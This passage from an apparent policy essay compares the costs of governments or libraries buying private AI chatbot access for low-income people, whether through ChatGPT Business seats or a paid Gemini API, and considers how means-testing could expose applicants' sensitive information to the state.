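Governments or charities could instead pay for private access. Buying a ChatGPT Business seat at the annual rate for a million people on low incomes would cost $240 million a year. This would be an expensive way to buy privacy, because much of the money would pay for unrelated features and a free setting already provides most of the protection from training.

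A public library could offer a simple assistant through a paid API for much less. At the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash in late 2026, 300 short requests a month for each of a million people would cost about $9.5 million a year, or $19 million once Google doubles the price in January 2027. The library would also have to pay for software, security and staff. It would need to decide who could see the questions and how long to keep them, since a commercial contract limits only Google's use of the data.

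Public programmes can also take privacy away from the people they mean to help. Madden and colleagues describe how American states have made mothers on public assistance submit to drug tests, fingerprinting and questions about their relationships. Someone who had to prove a low income to get a private chatbot would be giving sensitive information to the government to keep it from a company. A library could avoid this by offering the assistant to anyone with a card, without asking about income, though it would then spend some of the money on people who could have paid.
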